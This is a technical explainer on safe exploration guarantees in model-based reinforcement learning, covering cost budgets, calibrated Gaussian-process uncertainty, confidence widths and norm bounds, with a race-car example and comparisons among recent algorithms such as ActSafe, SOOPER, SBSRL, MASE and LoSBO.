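# Safe exploration guarantees for model-based reinforcement learning with calibrated uncertainty

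## The problem and what the guarantee promises

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error. The agent, for instance the control software of a robot, observes the state of a system, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many trials it adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to collect more reward. The best-known successes come from games and simulators, where a bad trial does no harm. On a physical machine, a bad trial can wreck the equipment or injure someone nearby, and the agent starts with little information about which trials are bad. Safe exploration is the problem of staying within a safety limit during learning as well as afterwards.

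One answer is a theorem about model-based reinforcement learning, where the agent learns to predict how the system responds to its actions and uses the predictions to choose a policy. Suppose the predictions have error bars wide enough to contain the system's true behavior, and the agent runs only policies that would stay within the limit in every system consistent with the error bars. Then, with a probability fixed in advance, no policy it runs breaks the limit.

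Three recent algorithms rest on this argument. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) proves it for the algorithm of the same name and bounds the number of trials needed to find a near-optimal policy. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, which can hand control to a cautious policy in the middle of a trial. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents SBSRL, which checks each policy against a finite number of sampled models. An overlapping group of researchers at ETH Zurich wrote all three papers, so the definitions are nearly the same.

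### Episodes and a learned model

A task on which both SOOPER and SBSRL ran in hardware will serve as an example. A remote-controlled race car has to reach a goal that lies behind some tyres, and it must not hit the tyres. The controller acts 60 times a second. At time step t the state s_t holds quantities such as the car's position and speed, and the action a_t holds commands such as steering and throttle. The next state follows from

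$$s_{t+1} = f^*(s_t, a_t) + w_t .$$

The function f\* is the true dynamics, which nobody knows exactly. It describes how the wheels grip, how the motor responds, and how long a command takes to arrive. The term w_t is random noise that differs at every step.

Learning proceeds in episodes. In episode n, the agent runs a policy π_n for T steps and records every transition (state, action, next state). Someone then returns the car to the start, and the agent uses all transitions recorded so far to choose π_{n+1}. Vignola and colleagues list the resets as a limitation, since a person usually has to reset a real machine by hand.

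A learned model is an estimate of f\* fitted to the recorded transitions. It lets the agent learn more from each episode, because a transition shows how the car behaves regardless of which policy produced it. More importantly for safety, the agent can use the model to simulate a candidate policy many times and predict the reward and the damage before the car moves. Without a model, the agent can only find out that a policy crashes the car by running it. But simulating with a wrong model is useless or even harmful, so the model must come with an estimate of how wrong it might be.

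### Reward, cost and budget

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It adds to the reward r(s, a) a second number at each step, the cost c(s, a), which measures harm. Both are non-negative and bounded; C_max is the largest cost one step can incur. In a navigation task the cost might be 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise. Vignola and colleagues, for the race car, used the kinetic energy lost in collisions with the obstacle. For a policy π and a dynamics function f, define the expected total cost

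$$J_c(\pi, f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t, a_t)\right], \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + w_t,$$

and J_r(π, f) in the same way for the reward. The expectation runs over the starting state and the noise. The agent's task is

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi, f^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi, f^*) \le d .$$

The cost budget d is the largest expected total cost per episode that counts as safe. If each collision has a cost of 1, d = 0.1 allows an average of one collision every ten episodes.

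One could instead subtract a penalty for harm from the reward and drop the constraint, but then a large enough reward can outweigh any amount of harm. Wendl and colleagues give this as a reason for keeping reward and harm separate, so that an agent cannot raise its score by behaving dangerously.

SOOPER uses a variant of the definition. In its theory, episodes have no fixed end, and a discount factor γ below 1 multiplies the cost at step t by γ^t. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 200 counts for about 0.13 of a collision at step 0. A discounted budget therefore allows more late harm than the same budget without discounting, which matters when someone copies d from a specification into a program.

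### Noise, and what more data can cure

Noise and epistemic uncertainty both prevent an exact prediction of the next state. The noise w_t has standard deviation σ_w, which stays the same however long the agent learns. The three papers assume the noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step. Epistemic uncertainty, written σ_n after n episodes, comes from lack of data. For example, if the car has never cornered at full speed, the model's prediction there is close to a guess, and a few fast corners would provide the missing data. The theorems average over the noise, as the expectation in J_c shows, but take the worst case over the epistemic uncertainty.

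A Gaussian process is a model that computes σ_n from a formula. It is a probability distribution over functions, and the user shapes it by choosing a kernel k(z, z′), which specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs z and z′ go together. Here an input z is a state-action pair, and each coordinate of the next state gets its own process. After data, and with a prior mean of zero, the prediction and its uncertainty are

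$$\mu_n(z) = \mathbf{k}_n(z)^\top (\mathbf{K}_n + \sigma_w^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{y}_n, \qquad \sigma_n^2(z) = k(z,z) - \mathbf{k}_n(z)^\top (\mathbf{K}_n + \sigma_w^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}_n(z),$$

where **y**_n lists the observed outputs, **k**_n(z) the kernel values between z and the earlier inputs, and **K**_n the kernel values among those inputs. Take k(z, z) = 1 and σ_w = 0.1. Before any data σ is 1. One observation at z brings it down to about 0.1 at that point and to 0.87 at a point whose kernel value with z is 0.5. A hundred observations at z bring it to 0.01, yet the next measurement there will still scatter by 0.1, because that part is noise. The observed values **y**_n do not appear in the formula for σ_n; only the places where the agent has collected data count. The weakness is scale. As and colleagues used Gaussian processes for a pendulum and a cart with a pole, and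 changed models for tasks with camera images.

A deep ensemble can replace the Gaussian process. It consists of several neural networks trained on the same data, usually from different random starting weights. The networks tend to agree where data are dense and diverge where data are thin, so the spread of their predictions can stand in for σ_n. Wendl and colleagues use the standard deviation across the networks for this purpose. In their practical version, As and colleagues define the set of plausible models as the members of the ensemble. Ensembles handle large inputs and millions of transitions, but no theorem like those for Gaussian processes supports them. Networks with the same architecture and the same gaps in their data can all agree on a wrong answer.

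With either model, the agent can form a confidence set of all dynamics functions that stay within β_n σ_n of the mean prediction at every state and action. Here σ_n is the model's standard deviation, and the confidence width β_n scales it into a bound on the model's error. A model is well-calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics lie in the confidence sets for every n simultaneously.

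### The exact statement

Under that condition, and given at least one policy known beforehand to be safe, As and colleagues prove for ActSafe that

$$\Pr\Big[\, J_c(\pi_n, f^*) \le d \;\text{ for every episode } n \,\Big] \;\ge\; 1 - \delta .$$

The user picks the probability δ before learning begins. The policy π_n is random because the agent chose it from randomly disturbed data, so a probability appears outside the bracket even though J_c is already an average.

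The words "for every episode" are inside the probability, so δ = 0.01 means a 99% chance that the policy is safe in every episode, however many there are. If the theorem instead gave each episode separately a 99% chance of having a safe policy, and the failures were independent, the chance of no failures over 500 episodes would be 0.99^500, less than 1%. The joint guarantee is possible because the confidence sets contain the true dynamics in all episodes at once with the required probability. This requires a multiplier β_n that grows as episodes accumulate.

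This is harder without a model. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an algorithm that estimates cost and gradient from a fresh batch of episodes before each policy update. Any batch can give a poor estimate, so their failure probability after K updates is K times the per-update figure, and the bound on the cost holds only up to a margin for estimation error. Under their condition, keeping the sampling error of a constraint value of size at most 1 below 0.05, with a total failure probability of 5% over 1,000 updates, requires about 9,000 episodes per update for the value estimate alone. A separate requirement for the gradient grows with the number of policy parameters. The value estimates alone therefore need nine million episodes in total, which calls for a simulator, and they train in one before moving the finished policy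 to a humanoid robot and a small drone. However, their method can start from an unsafe policy and needs no confidence set around the dynamics.

The guarantees in the ETH papers differ in their details. The SBSRL guarantee holds with probability 1 − 2δ because its proof requires the confidence sets to contain the true model and at least one sampled model to lie close to it, and each condition can fail with probability δ. A user who wants 95% overall sets δ to 0.025. SOOPER bounds the discounted cost of the combined behaviour, meaning the learned policy plus any switch to the fallback policy.

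The formula involves two sources of randomness that are easy to confuse. δ covers the first, which is the data collected during learning. Suppose 1,000 laboratories each carry out the whole learning process from scratch with δ = 0.05 and d = 25. On average, at least 950 of them never run a policy whose expected cost exceeds 25. In the others, 50 or fewer on average, the data happened to leave the truth outside the confidence sets. The theorem guarantees nothing in those cases, and expected cost can be as high as T times C_max.

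The other layer is the randomness within an episode, which comes from the starting state and the noise. The expectation averages over this randomness, so even in the 950 good laboratories, a single episode can have a cost far above 25.

### A policy that passes

A policy can meet the budget d on average and still far exceed it in some episodes. If d = 25, a policy that costs 0 in 90% of episodes and 200 in the other 10% has a mean cost of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 200 = 20. It is therefore safe under every theorem above, while a policy that costs 26 in every episode is unsafe.

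Whether this is absurd depends on what the cost measures. If it measures gearbox wear, limiting the mean is sensible, and the 10% of bad episodes are just expensive. If a cost of 200 means that someone is in hospital, the mean is the wrong quantity to limit. Since costs are non-negative, Markov's inequality implies that the probability of an episode's cost being at least x is at most d/x. For d = 25 and x = 200, this bound is 12.5%, so the 90/10 policy, at 10%, is already close to the worst that the budget allows.

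The theorem still holds if an agent runs the 90/10 policy for 100 episodes. On average, ten of those episodes will have cost 200, and the chance that none will is about 3 in 100,000.

The 10% can also come from the starting state rather than from noise, because J_c averages over starting states. If one episode in ten starts in an awkward corner, a policy that always fails from that corner can still count as safe. Someone who saw the car start there would expect that episode to fail.

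The budget is also hard to check by experiment. One observed cost of 200 doesn't show that a policy violates it, because the bound applies to the mean. Wendl and colleagues estimate costs in their simulations from batches of 128 trajectories, a reasonable number. But for the 90/10 policy, whose cost has a standard deviation of 60, the average of 128 trajectories would exceed 25 about one time in seven, even though the true mean is 20.

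SOOPER's proof also bounds only expected cost, like those of the other two algorithms, even though SOOPER tracks the cost actually incurred in the current episode. Before each action, it adds to this running total a pessimistic estimate of the fallback policy's expected remaining cost, and it switches to the fallback if the sum reaches d. Because the estimate is of an expectation, an episode can still exceed d. Suppose the car has incurred 15 of its budget of 25, and the fallback's remaining cost is 8 on average. The sum is 23, so the car does not switch, but the remaining cost may turn out to be 40.

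### Other limits one might ask for

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sets out seven common ways to formulate a safety constraint, including a limit on an expected total, and proves how some of them imply others. It attributes the popularity of the expected total to its having the same form as the total reward, so the two can be combined in one sum and standard methods for maximising reward still apply.

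The strictest guarantees limit the cost of every step. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a Mars rover, where a single violation may end the mission, so safety on average is not enough. Their algorithm, MASE, estimates the cost function with an error bound, and at each step it allows only actions whose estimated cost plus error bound is below that step's threshold. If it finds no such action, it executes an emergency stop, which returns the agent to its initial state. With high probability, no step during training exceeds its threshold.

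MASE also covers limits on the realised total of each episode by setting the threshold at each step to the limit minus the total so far. If the limit is 25 and the total so far is 15, the next step may add at most 10, so an agent that obeys the threshold at every step never finishes above 25.

MASE requires a stop action that is available in every state and certain to work. Wendl and colleagues object that such an action can in effect stop time. The race car shows why this is a strong assumption, since at speed no command can bring it safely back to the start line. The 2023 paper partly concedes the point, saying that where human intervention is expensive, the agent should learn a policy for getting back by itself, but it leaves that to later work. MASE offers stronger safety under a stronger assumption, and it looks like the better choice for a machine that has a dependable stop, such as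 a slow arm behind a fence.

A weaker requirement is that the agent be safe only at the end of training. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and Lagrangian methods work on the same CMDP with the same budget. A Lagrangian method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and raises λ when the measured cost exceeds d, so the agent learns where the limit is by exceeding it. Vignola and colleagues note that algorithms in this family satisfy the constraint only at convergence and may violate it during training. Such violations are not a problem when the agent trains in a simulator.

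The table shows how each kind of limit applies to the 90/10 policy, assuming a bad episode consists of 200 steps in a forbidden zone at cost 1 per step.

| Limit | Requirement | 90/10 policy | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost, every episode | mean ≤ 25 | safe (20) | ActSafe, SBSRL; SOOPER with discounting |
| Expected total cost, final policy only | mean ≤ 25 after training | safe (20) | CPO, Lagrangian methods |
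| Chance of entering the zone in an episode | at most 5% | unsafe (10%) | Mestres and colleagues' method, up to a margin |
| Realised total cost, each episode | never above 25 | unsafe | MASE, with remaining budget as threshold |
| Every step | never in the zone | unsafe | MASE |

Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. name limits on particular states as future work, so their theorems do not yet cover them.

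### When the budget does protect states

Some protection of states can still come out of an expected-cost theorem, if the user chooses the cost and the budget for that purpose. Let the cost be 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, without discounting. The total cost of an episode is then the number of steps spent in unsafe states. An episode that contains any such step has a total of at least 1, which gives the inequality that the 2024 survey by Wachi and colleagues uses to connect the two formulations:

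$$\Pr[\text{some state in the episode is unsafe}] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}] \;\le\; d .$$

A budget of d = 0.05 therefore caps the chance of entering the zone at 5% per episode. Mestres and colleagues make the same observation and add that the two constraints are not equivalent. For example, the 90/10 policy enters the zone in 10% of episodes and spends an average of 20 steps there across all episodes. A user who would tolerate a 10% chance of entry has to set d = 0.1, which rules out this policy because its mean is 200 times the budget. Constraining the expected cost is sound but can be very conservative when bad episodes are long.

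The inequality also combines the two layers of chance into one bound. Over N episodes, the probability that the agent ever enters an unsafe state is at most δ + N·d. With δ = 0.05, N = 500 and d = 0.0001, that is at most 10%. With d = 25, the bound exceeds 1 and gives no information.

At d = 0, a policy meets the budget only if it has zero probability of visiting a state with positive cost, because a sum of non-negative terms has mean zero only if every term is zero with probability one. The papers assume Gaussian noise, which is unbounded and gives every region of the state space some probability after a single step. No policy can therefore meet d = 0 if the states with positive cost occupy any volume. SBSRL also rules out d = 0 because it requires an initial policy whose cost is strictly below d, and the cost cannot be negative. With bounded noise, a careful policy could meet d = 0, and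 As and colleagues say that their framework extends to noise distributions that include bounded ones. With Gaussian noise, the closest alternative is a small positive d.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (Curi, Lederer and colleagues, 2022) instead limits the expected future cost at every state the agent visits, whereas the CMDP budget applies once, to an average over starting states. The expected future cost from a state includes its immediate cost, and the cost after that has a smallest possible value. So if a state's immediate cost is above some level, its future cost must be above a matching level. An agent that only visits states with future cost below that second level therefore stays out of the unsafe region.

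### Why the agent cannot start from nothing

All of these guarantees require some knowledge before the first episode. With no data and no assumptions, an agent must treat every dynamics function as possible, including one in which braking makes the car accelerate. The worst-case cost of every policy is then as high as the cost function permits, so the agent cannot certify any policy as safe, even doing nothing. As and colleagues call safety under such conditions "unrealistic", and Vignola and colleagues call the problem ill-posed. Their theorems therefore assume a bound B on the complexity of the true dynamics and a safe seed, meaning one or more policies already known to be safe. In SOOPER, the fallback policy is the safe seed. The agent cannot replace these assumptions with experience, because collecting the first episode means running some policy on the real machine, unless the data come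 from a simulator or from a log that someone else took the risk of recording.

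## When a model's uncertainty counts as calibrated

All the safety theorems need a well-calibrated model. Written out in full, the condition is

$$\Pr\Big[\,|\mu_{n,j}(z) - f^*_j(z)| \le \beta_n\,\sigma_{n,j}(z)\ \text{ for all } n \ge 0,\ \text{all } z \text{ and all } j \le d_s \Big] \;\ge\; 1-\delta ,$$

where z is a state-action pair and j runs over the d_s coordinates of the state, such as position and speed. As and colleagues call a model with this property "all-time well-calibrated". The requirement is strict because the agent chooses its next policy after seeing the data, and an optimiser that searches for high reward tends to find the inputs where the model's predictions are too good. If the error bars are right at 99% of inputs, the optimiser can still pick from the other 1%.

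### The forecasting sense of the word

Forecasters use "calibrated" for a weaker property. A rain forecast is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. A model that predicts numbers is calibrated in this sense if, on average over the data, its 90% intervals contain 90% of the outcomes, its 50% intervals contain 50%, and so on.

The race car shows that a model can have one of the two properties and be far from having the other. In a corner of 5 m radius, a car at speed v needs a sideways acceleration of v²/5 to hold its line. Suppose the tyres can supply at most 5 m/s², so that the car slides above 5 m/s. The agent has recorded 1,000 corners, all below that speed, and has fitted the rule v²/5 with a standard deviation of 0.1 at every speed. Its 90% intervals contain about 900 of these outcomes, so it passes the forecaster's test. At 8 m/s, a speed the agent has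 never tried, the model predicts 12.8 m/s² but the true value is 5, an error of 78 standard deviations. A planner that uses this model to look for a fast lap will plan to take the corner at 8 m/s, and the real car will leave the track.

A few fast corners in the record might not expose the problem. If 20 of the 1,000 corners were at 8 m/s and the intervals missed all of them, the model would still reach 90% coverage overall by covering 900 of the 980 slow ones.

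A different weakness of the theorems' definition is that error bars can be far too wide and still satisfy it. A model with an error bar of 1,000 m/s² everywhere is well-calibrated in this sense, but no interesting policy looks safe under that model. The definition also concerns f\* itself, whereas a forecaster's interval has to allow for noise in the outcome.

### How a Gaussian process earns the property

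A Gaussian process can meet the strict definition if the user supplies some facts in advance. One is a prior mean μ_0, for instance the prediction of a simulator. The formula for σ_n stays the same as with a prior mean of zero, and the prediction for coordinate j becomes

$$\mu_{n,j}(z) = \mu_{0,j}(z) + \mathbf{k}_n(z)^\top(\mathbf{K}_n+\sigma_w^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\big(\mathbf{y}_{n,j}-\mu_{0,j}(\mathbf{Z}_n)\big),$$

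where **Z**_n lists the inputs visited so far. The process learns the gap between the simulator and the machine, and far from the data its prediction falls back to the simulator's.

The user must also supply the kernel, which sets σ_n and defines a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space or RKHS. The space contains every weighted sum of kernel functions, f = Σ α_i k(·, z_i), and the limits of such sums. Each function in it has a norm, which for a weighted sum is

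$$\|f\|_k = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \alpha_i\alpha_j\, k(z_i,z_j)} .$$

Vignola and colleagues use B to bound the norm of each coordinate of f\* − μ_0, so a more accurate simulator allows a smaller B.

In more familiar terms, B limits how large a function can get and how steeply it can change:

$$|f(z)| \le B\sqrt{k(z,z)}, \qquad |f(z)-f(z')| \le B\sqrt{k(z,z)+k(z',z')-2k(z,z')} .$$

If k(z, z) = 1 everywhere and B = 1, the truth can differ from the simulator by at most 1 at any input. Between two inputs whose kernel value is 0.99, that difference can change by at most 0.14. A function that changes by 1 between those two inputs has a norm of at least 7.

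*On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) proves the error bound that SBSRL uses. The paper studies how to choose among infinitely many options with noisy payoffs, but the proof also applies to dynamics, one state coordinate at a time. It splits the prediction error at z into two parts. The first part exists even without noise, because the formula for the posterior mean pulls it away from f\* and towards the prior. This part is at most B σ_n(z). The second part comes from noise and is at most σ_n(z) times a random number that measures how much noise has accumulated over the run. That number is the same for every z, so a bound on it covers all inputs at once, including those the agent has never visited.

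To cover all episodes at once, the proof uses the noise to construct a nonnegative quantity whose mean is at most 1, however long the run lasts. If the accumulated noise ever exceeds its bound, this quantity exceeds 1/δ. Applying Markov's inequality at the first moment this happens shows that the probability of the noise ever exceeding its bound is at most δ. The argument holds even when the agent chooses each input based on earlier measurements, as a learning agent does.

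### Information gain and the width β_n

The bound on accumulated noise depends on how much there is to learn. The information gain measures this:

$$\Gamma_N = \max_{N \text{ inputs}} \tfrac12 \ln\det\!\big(\mathbf{I}+\sigma_w^{-2}\mathbf{K}\big),$$

where **K** holds the kernel values among the N inputs. With k(z, z) = 1 and σ_w = 0.1, a single measurement gives ½ ln 101 ≈ 2.3. A hundred measurements at one input give only 4.6, because after the first few there is little left to learn there. A hundred measurements at inputs with kernel value 0 between them give 231. The maximum depends on how many nearly unrelated inputs fit into the domain.

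For the squared-exponential kernel, whose functions are very smooth, Chowdhury and Gopalan quote a growth rate of (ln N)^(D+1), where D is the number of input coordinates. For Matérn kernels, whose functions are rougher, they quote a power of N.

The version that Vignola and colleagues print for dynamics, after n episodes of T steps, is

$$\beta_n = B + \sqrt{2\Big(\Gamma_{nT} + 1 + \ln\frac{d_s}{\delta}\Big)} .$$

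For B = 1, Γ = 50, d_s = 4 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm of d_s/δ = 80 is 4.38 and the bracket comes to 55.38. The square root of twice that is 10.52, so β is about 11.5, almost all of it from the noise term. Reducing δ to 0.0005 would raise β only to about 12.

The theorem of Chowdhury and Gopalan looks slightly different:

$$\beta = B + R\sqrt{2\big(\Gamma + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\big)} .$$

1/δ becomes d_s/δ because the failure probability δ is split equally among the d_s coordinates, which adds 0.13 to β in the example. The factor R needs more care because the formula in SBSRL does not include it. R bounds the noise, whose tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R.

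The difference comes from how the two papers set up the Gaussian process. Chowdhury and Gopalan prove their theorem for a process that adds roughly 1 to the diagonal of **K**, whatever the noise, while SBSRL adds σ_w². *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn et al., 2024) gives a form that covers both, in which adding λ to the diagonal makes the factor in front of the square root R/√λ. This factor equals 1 when R = σ_w and λ = σ_w², so SBSRL's formula is correct as printed for its own convention.

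Mixing the conventions gives a wrong β that looks reasonable. With σ_w = 0.1, combining a process that uses λ = 0.01 with a width that keeps R = 0.1 in front gives a β of about 2.05 instead of 11.5. Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem doesn't cover this combination, but they used it in their simulations, setting λ = R² and taking β from the formula with R in front. They were measuring lost reward, so the mistake could at worst make their algorithm less efficient. In a safety proof, it would make the confidence set more than five times too narrow.

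### Why implementations use 2

Practitioners rarely use a β as large as 11.5. Fiedler and colleagues list implementations of safe learning algorithms that fix β at 2, 3 or 4, and they know of none before their own that computed it from a theorem. The value 2 comes from the fact that, if f\* were a random draw from the Gaussian process, it would lie within two standard deviations of the mean with a probability of about 95% at any one input picked beforehand. The safety theorems, however, concern a fixed f\* and all inputs at once. Where σ_n is 0.05, the error bound is 0.58 with the theorem's β and 0.1 with β = 2.

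Fiedler and colleagues tested the rule of thumb on functions whose norm they knew. They generated 100 functions on the interval from −2 to 2, each with norm 10, and drew 10,000 data sets for each, with 100 noisy measurements at inputs between 0 and 1. They checked whether the function stayed within two standard deviations of the model's mean everywhere. On average it left this band in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions, so the result depended heavily on the function. As with the car that has only cornered slowly, the data covered only part of the domain. Far from the data, σ is 1 and the band reaches 2, while a function of norm 10 can reach 10.

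They also ran SafeOpt, a 2015 algorithm that tunes parameters by trial and may only try settings whose performance stays above a threshold. Its confidence set surrounds the performance function instead of the dynamics, but the mathematics is the same. With β = 2, 2,862 of 10,000 runs tried an unsafe setting. When β was calculated from the theorem using the true norm and δ = 0.01, no runs did.

Part of the gap between 11.5 and 2 is avoidable. The formula uses the largest information gain that any set of inputs could have produced, but the agent knows which inputs it visited. Fiedler and colleagues take a bound from a 2013 doctoral thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori that needs only the actual kernel matrix:

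$$\beta_n = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\Big(\mathbf{I}+\tfrac1\lambda \mathbf{K}_n\Big) + 2\ln\tfrac1\delta} .$$

Suppose the agent has made 100 measurements at a single input, in a domain large enough for 100 unrelated measurements. With B = 1, d_s = 4 and δ = 0.05 as before, and δ again split over the coordinates, the worst-case formula gives a β of 22.7 and the data-dependent one gives 5.2, and both are valid. Earlier experiments that Fiedler and colleagues cite found that data-dependent widths like these were often not much larger than those from the usual rules of thumb.

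### Nobody knows B

The formula requires a value for B, and there is no good way to find one. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of writing the RKHS norm. For many kernels the norm is a kind of energy that penalises rapid variation, which helps intuition, but they found no realistic case in which prior knowledge about a machine gives a numerical upper bound. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for the knowledge that engineers typically have, and calls the assumption of a known bound a severe limitation.

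Measurements can prove that a proposed B is too small, but no finite number of them can prove that it is large enough. Among all functions that pass through a given set of noise-free measurements, one has the smallest norm, which is easy to compute. The true function's norm is at least that large and may be far larger. In the car example, the measurements from slow corners follow a smooth curve that fits a modest B, and they don't show the change at 5 m/s.

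Guessing B too low is dangerous. When Fiedler and colleagues repeated their SafeOpt experiment with B = 2.5 for the function of norm 10, 1,338 of the 10,000 runs tried an unsafe setting, although δ = 0.01 allows about 100. Although B contributed only 1 of the 11.5 in the worked case, it matters most when the agent has little data, because the noise term is still small then. That is also when a safe learner first moves beyond the settings it knows.

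Guessing too high a bound B on the function's norm can stop the agent from learning. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) ran SafeOpt on a function with norm 5. With B = 1, SafeOpt made unsafe trials. With B = 25, it stayed safe but didn't find the best setting in the trials it had.

Their own algorithm estimates B from the data at each step. It generates 1,000 random functions from the kernel's space that agree with the measurements up to noise, computes their norms, discards some of the largest, and takes the largest that remains. A result from scenario optimisation determines how many it may discard, which is nearly 80 with their settings. If the true function's norm is drawn from the same distribution as the random functions' norms, then with 99% confidence the estimate is high enough with probability at least 90%. In a test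 on 200 functions with known norms, the estimate was too low twice.

Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about the distribution is the weak point. The true function f\* is fixed and nobody can sample from the process that produced it, so the random functions act as a prior belief about f\*. They reply that assuming a value for B also restricts what f\* can be, and that their version at least improves with data. That seems fair, but their test on 200 functions doesn't settle the question, because they built those functions from random kernel sums much like the ones their method uses. The dynamics of a tyre that suddenly loses grip may not resemble any of them. The hardware evidence is one run on a pendulum, in which the algorithm tuned two controller parameters over 30 trials, none of them unsafe.

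Tokmak and colleagues also point out that using the true norm over the whole domain can be too cautious, because functions tend to be roughest in unsafe regions. Their example is a system whose state is multiplied by a at every step. The state shrinks toward zero for a = 0.9999 and grows without limit for a = 1.0001, so a tiny change in a greatly changes the outcome. An agent that stays in the safe region doesn't need a B large enough to cover this jump, so their algorithm computes separate norms on small cubes around the points it has tried.

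Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, replace the assumption about random draws with one about smoothness. They compute the smallest-norm function that passes through the data on increasingly dense grids. Its norm rises towards the true norm, and if f\* is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, the gap closes at a rate given by theory as the grid spacing h shrinks. They fit the curve c − c′h^b to the squared norms and use c, its value at zero spacing, as the estimate of the squared true norm. A second algorithm uses the same rate to estimate an upper bound.

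The method works for Matérn-type kernels but not for the squared exponential. It also needs noise-free measurements throughout the domain, so measuring must be safe everywhere. That is practical when approximating a slow controller that can be queried at will. An exploring agent can't measure on a dense grid in regions it is trying to avoid. A simulator would permit the grid, but the B in SBSRL concerns the difference between the simulator and the machine, so simulator measurements alone wouldn't be enough.

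### The wrong kernel

B is defined only relative to a kernel, and f\* may not lie in that kernel's space. Tokmak and colleagues consider this a mild restriction, since for many kernels the space contains functions arbitrarily close to any continuous one. Fiedler and colleagues consider the assumption much more delicate, and the car example supports their view. The car's sideways acceleration has a kink at 5 m/s, but the space of the squared-exponential kernel contains only infinitely smooth functions. Functions in this space can approximate the kink closely, but their norms grow without limit as the approximation improves. No B is correct for the kink itself, and a B that is correct for a close approximation may be huge. The space of a sufficiently rough Matérn kernel can include the kink, but this kernel has a larger information gain and therefore a larger β.

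The choice of kernel includes its length scale, the distance over which the kernel value drops off. A function in the space for a short length scale may not be in the space for a longer one, even within the squared-exponential family. However, every function in the space for the longer scale is also in the space for the shorter one, and its norm grows by at most the ratio of the scales to the power D/2. For a cart with a pole, which has four state coordinates and one action (D = 5), halving the length scale as a precaution can multiply B by up to 2^2.5, or about 5.7. The information gain also grows, so the agent learns more slowly.

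In practice, users fit the length scale to the data and then use the same data to compute μ_n and σ_n. The theorem doesn't cover this, because its proof fixes the kernel before the first measurement. For example, the data from the slow corners lie on a gentle curve, so the fit favours a long length scale, which makes σ_n dangerously small at 8 m/s.

Fiedler and colleagues write that guarantees for fitting the kernel to data are only slowly emerging, and they leave such fitting out of their analysis. A 2019 scheme by Berkenkamp and colleagues shortens the length scale and raises the norm bound B during the run until the function space contains the true function. It doesn't guarantee when that happens, and Fiedler and colleagues warn that such schemes might try unsafe inputs before then. A user who wants the theorem to apply has to choose the kernel beforehand and err towards short length scales.

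An exact Gaussian process becomes too slow on large data sets, so users replace it with an approximation, which shrinks the function space. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) gives a confidence bound for one such approximation. The bound has the same structure as the one for the exact process, still requires B, and adds a term for the largest error the approximation makes anywhere.

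### Noise that is not Gaussian

The objection about noise assumptions has the best answers. Chowdhury and Gopalan's bound already covers all noise with Gaussian-like tails, including any bounded noise. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) also covers noise with heavier tails, including cases where the user knows only the noise variance. It also treats correlated noise, such as a gust of wind that pushes a drone the same way for many steps.

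Heavier-tailed noise makes the bound wider. Suppose a grid of 1,000 points covers the input domain closely enough, δ is 0.05, and the bound only has to hold for one data set. The multiplier on the noise part of the error is then 4.75 for Gaussian-like noise and 200 if the user knows only the variance. The multipliers differ this much because 1/δ enters through a logarithm for Gaussian-like noise and through a square root when only the variance is known.

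Teutsch and colleagues also keep the two parts of the error separate instead of multiplying both by σ_n. At an input that the agent has measured 100 times with σ_w = 0.1, σ_n is 0.01, so the older bound adds 0.01 B for the pull towards the prior, while theirs adds 0.0001 B. A cautious guess for B therefore barely widens the bound where data are plentiful. It still has its full effect at the edge of the known region, where the agent decides whether to go further, and the method still requires the user to know both B and the kernel.

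If the noise is bounded, a guarantee can hold without a failure probability. In *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026) derive this kind of guarantee for functions with several outputs, in the same form as the usual Gaussian process bounds.

These results fix the calibration assumption, but the safe exploration theorems also rely on Gaussian noise elsewhere. Vignola and colleagues say they could allow other noise with Gaussian-like tails if the costs, rewards, dynamics and policies were all Lipschitz continuous (limited in how fast they can change). The number of episodes in their bound would then grow exponentially with episode length.

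### Safety without a norm bound

Fiedler and colleagues conclude that safety shouldn't depend on B at all. Their alternative, LoSBO, uses two numbers that an engineer can interpret: a limit L on how fast the performance function changes and a limit E on the size of the measurement noise. If a trial at x gave the measurement y, then every setting x′ with

$$y - E - L\,\|x-x'\| \;\ge\; h$$

has a true performance above the threshold h. With y = 1, E = 0.2, L = 2 and h = 0, everything within a distance of 0.4 is safe to try. The proof takes one line and the guarantee holds with certainty. The Gaussian process still suggests which safe setting to try next, so a bad kernel or a bad β can waste trials but can't cause an unsafe one. In their simulations LoSBO also performed better than SafeOpt with a rigorous β on several classes of functions, although they have no proof that it explores well and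 suspect that there are cases where it doesn't.

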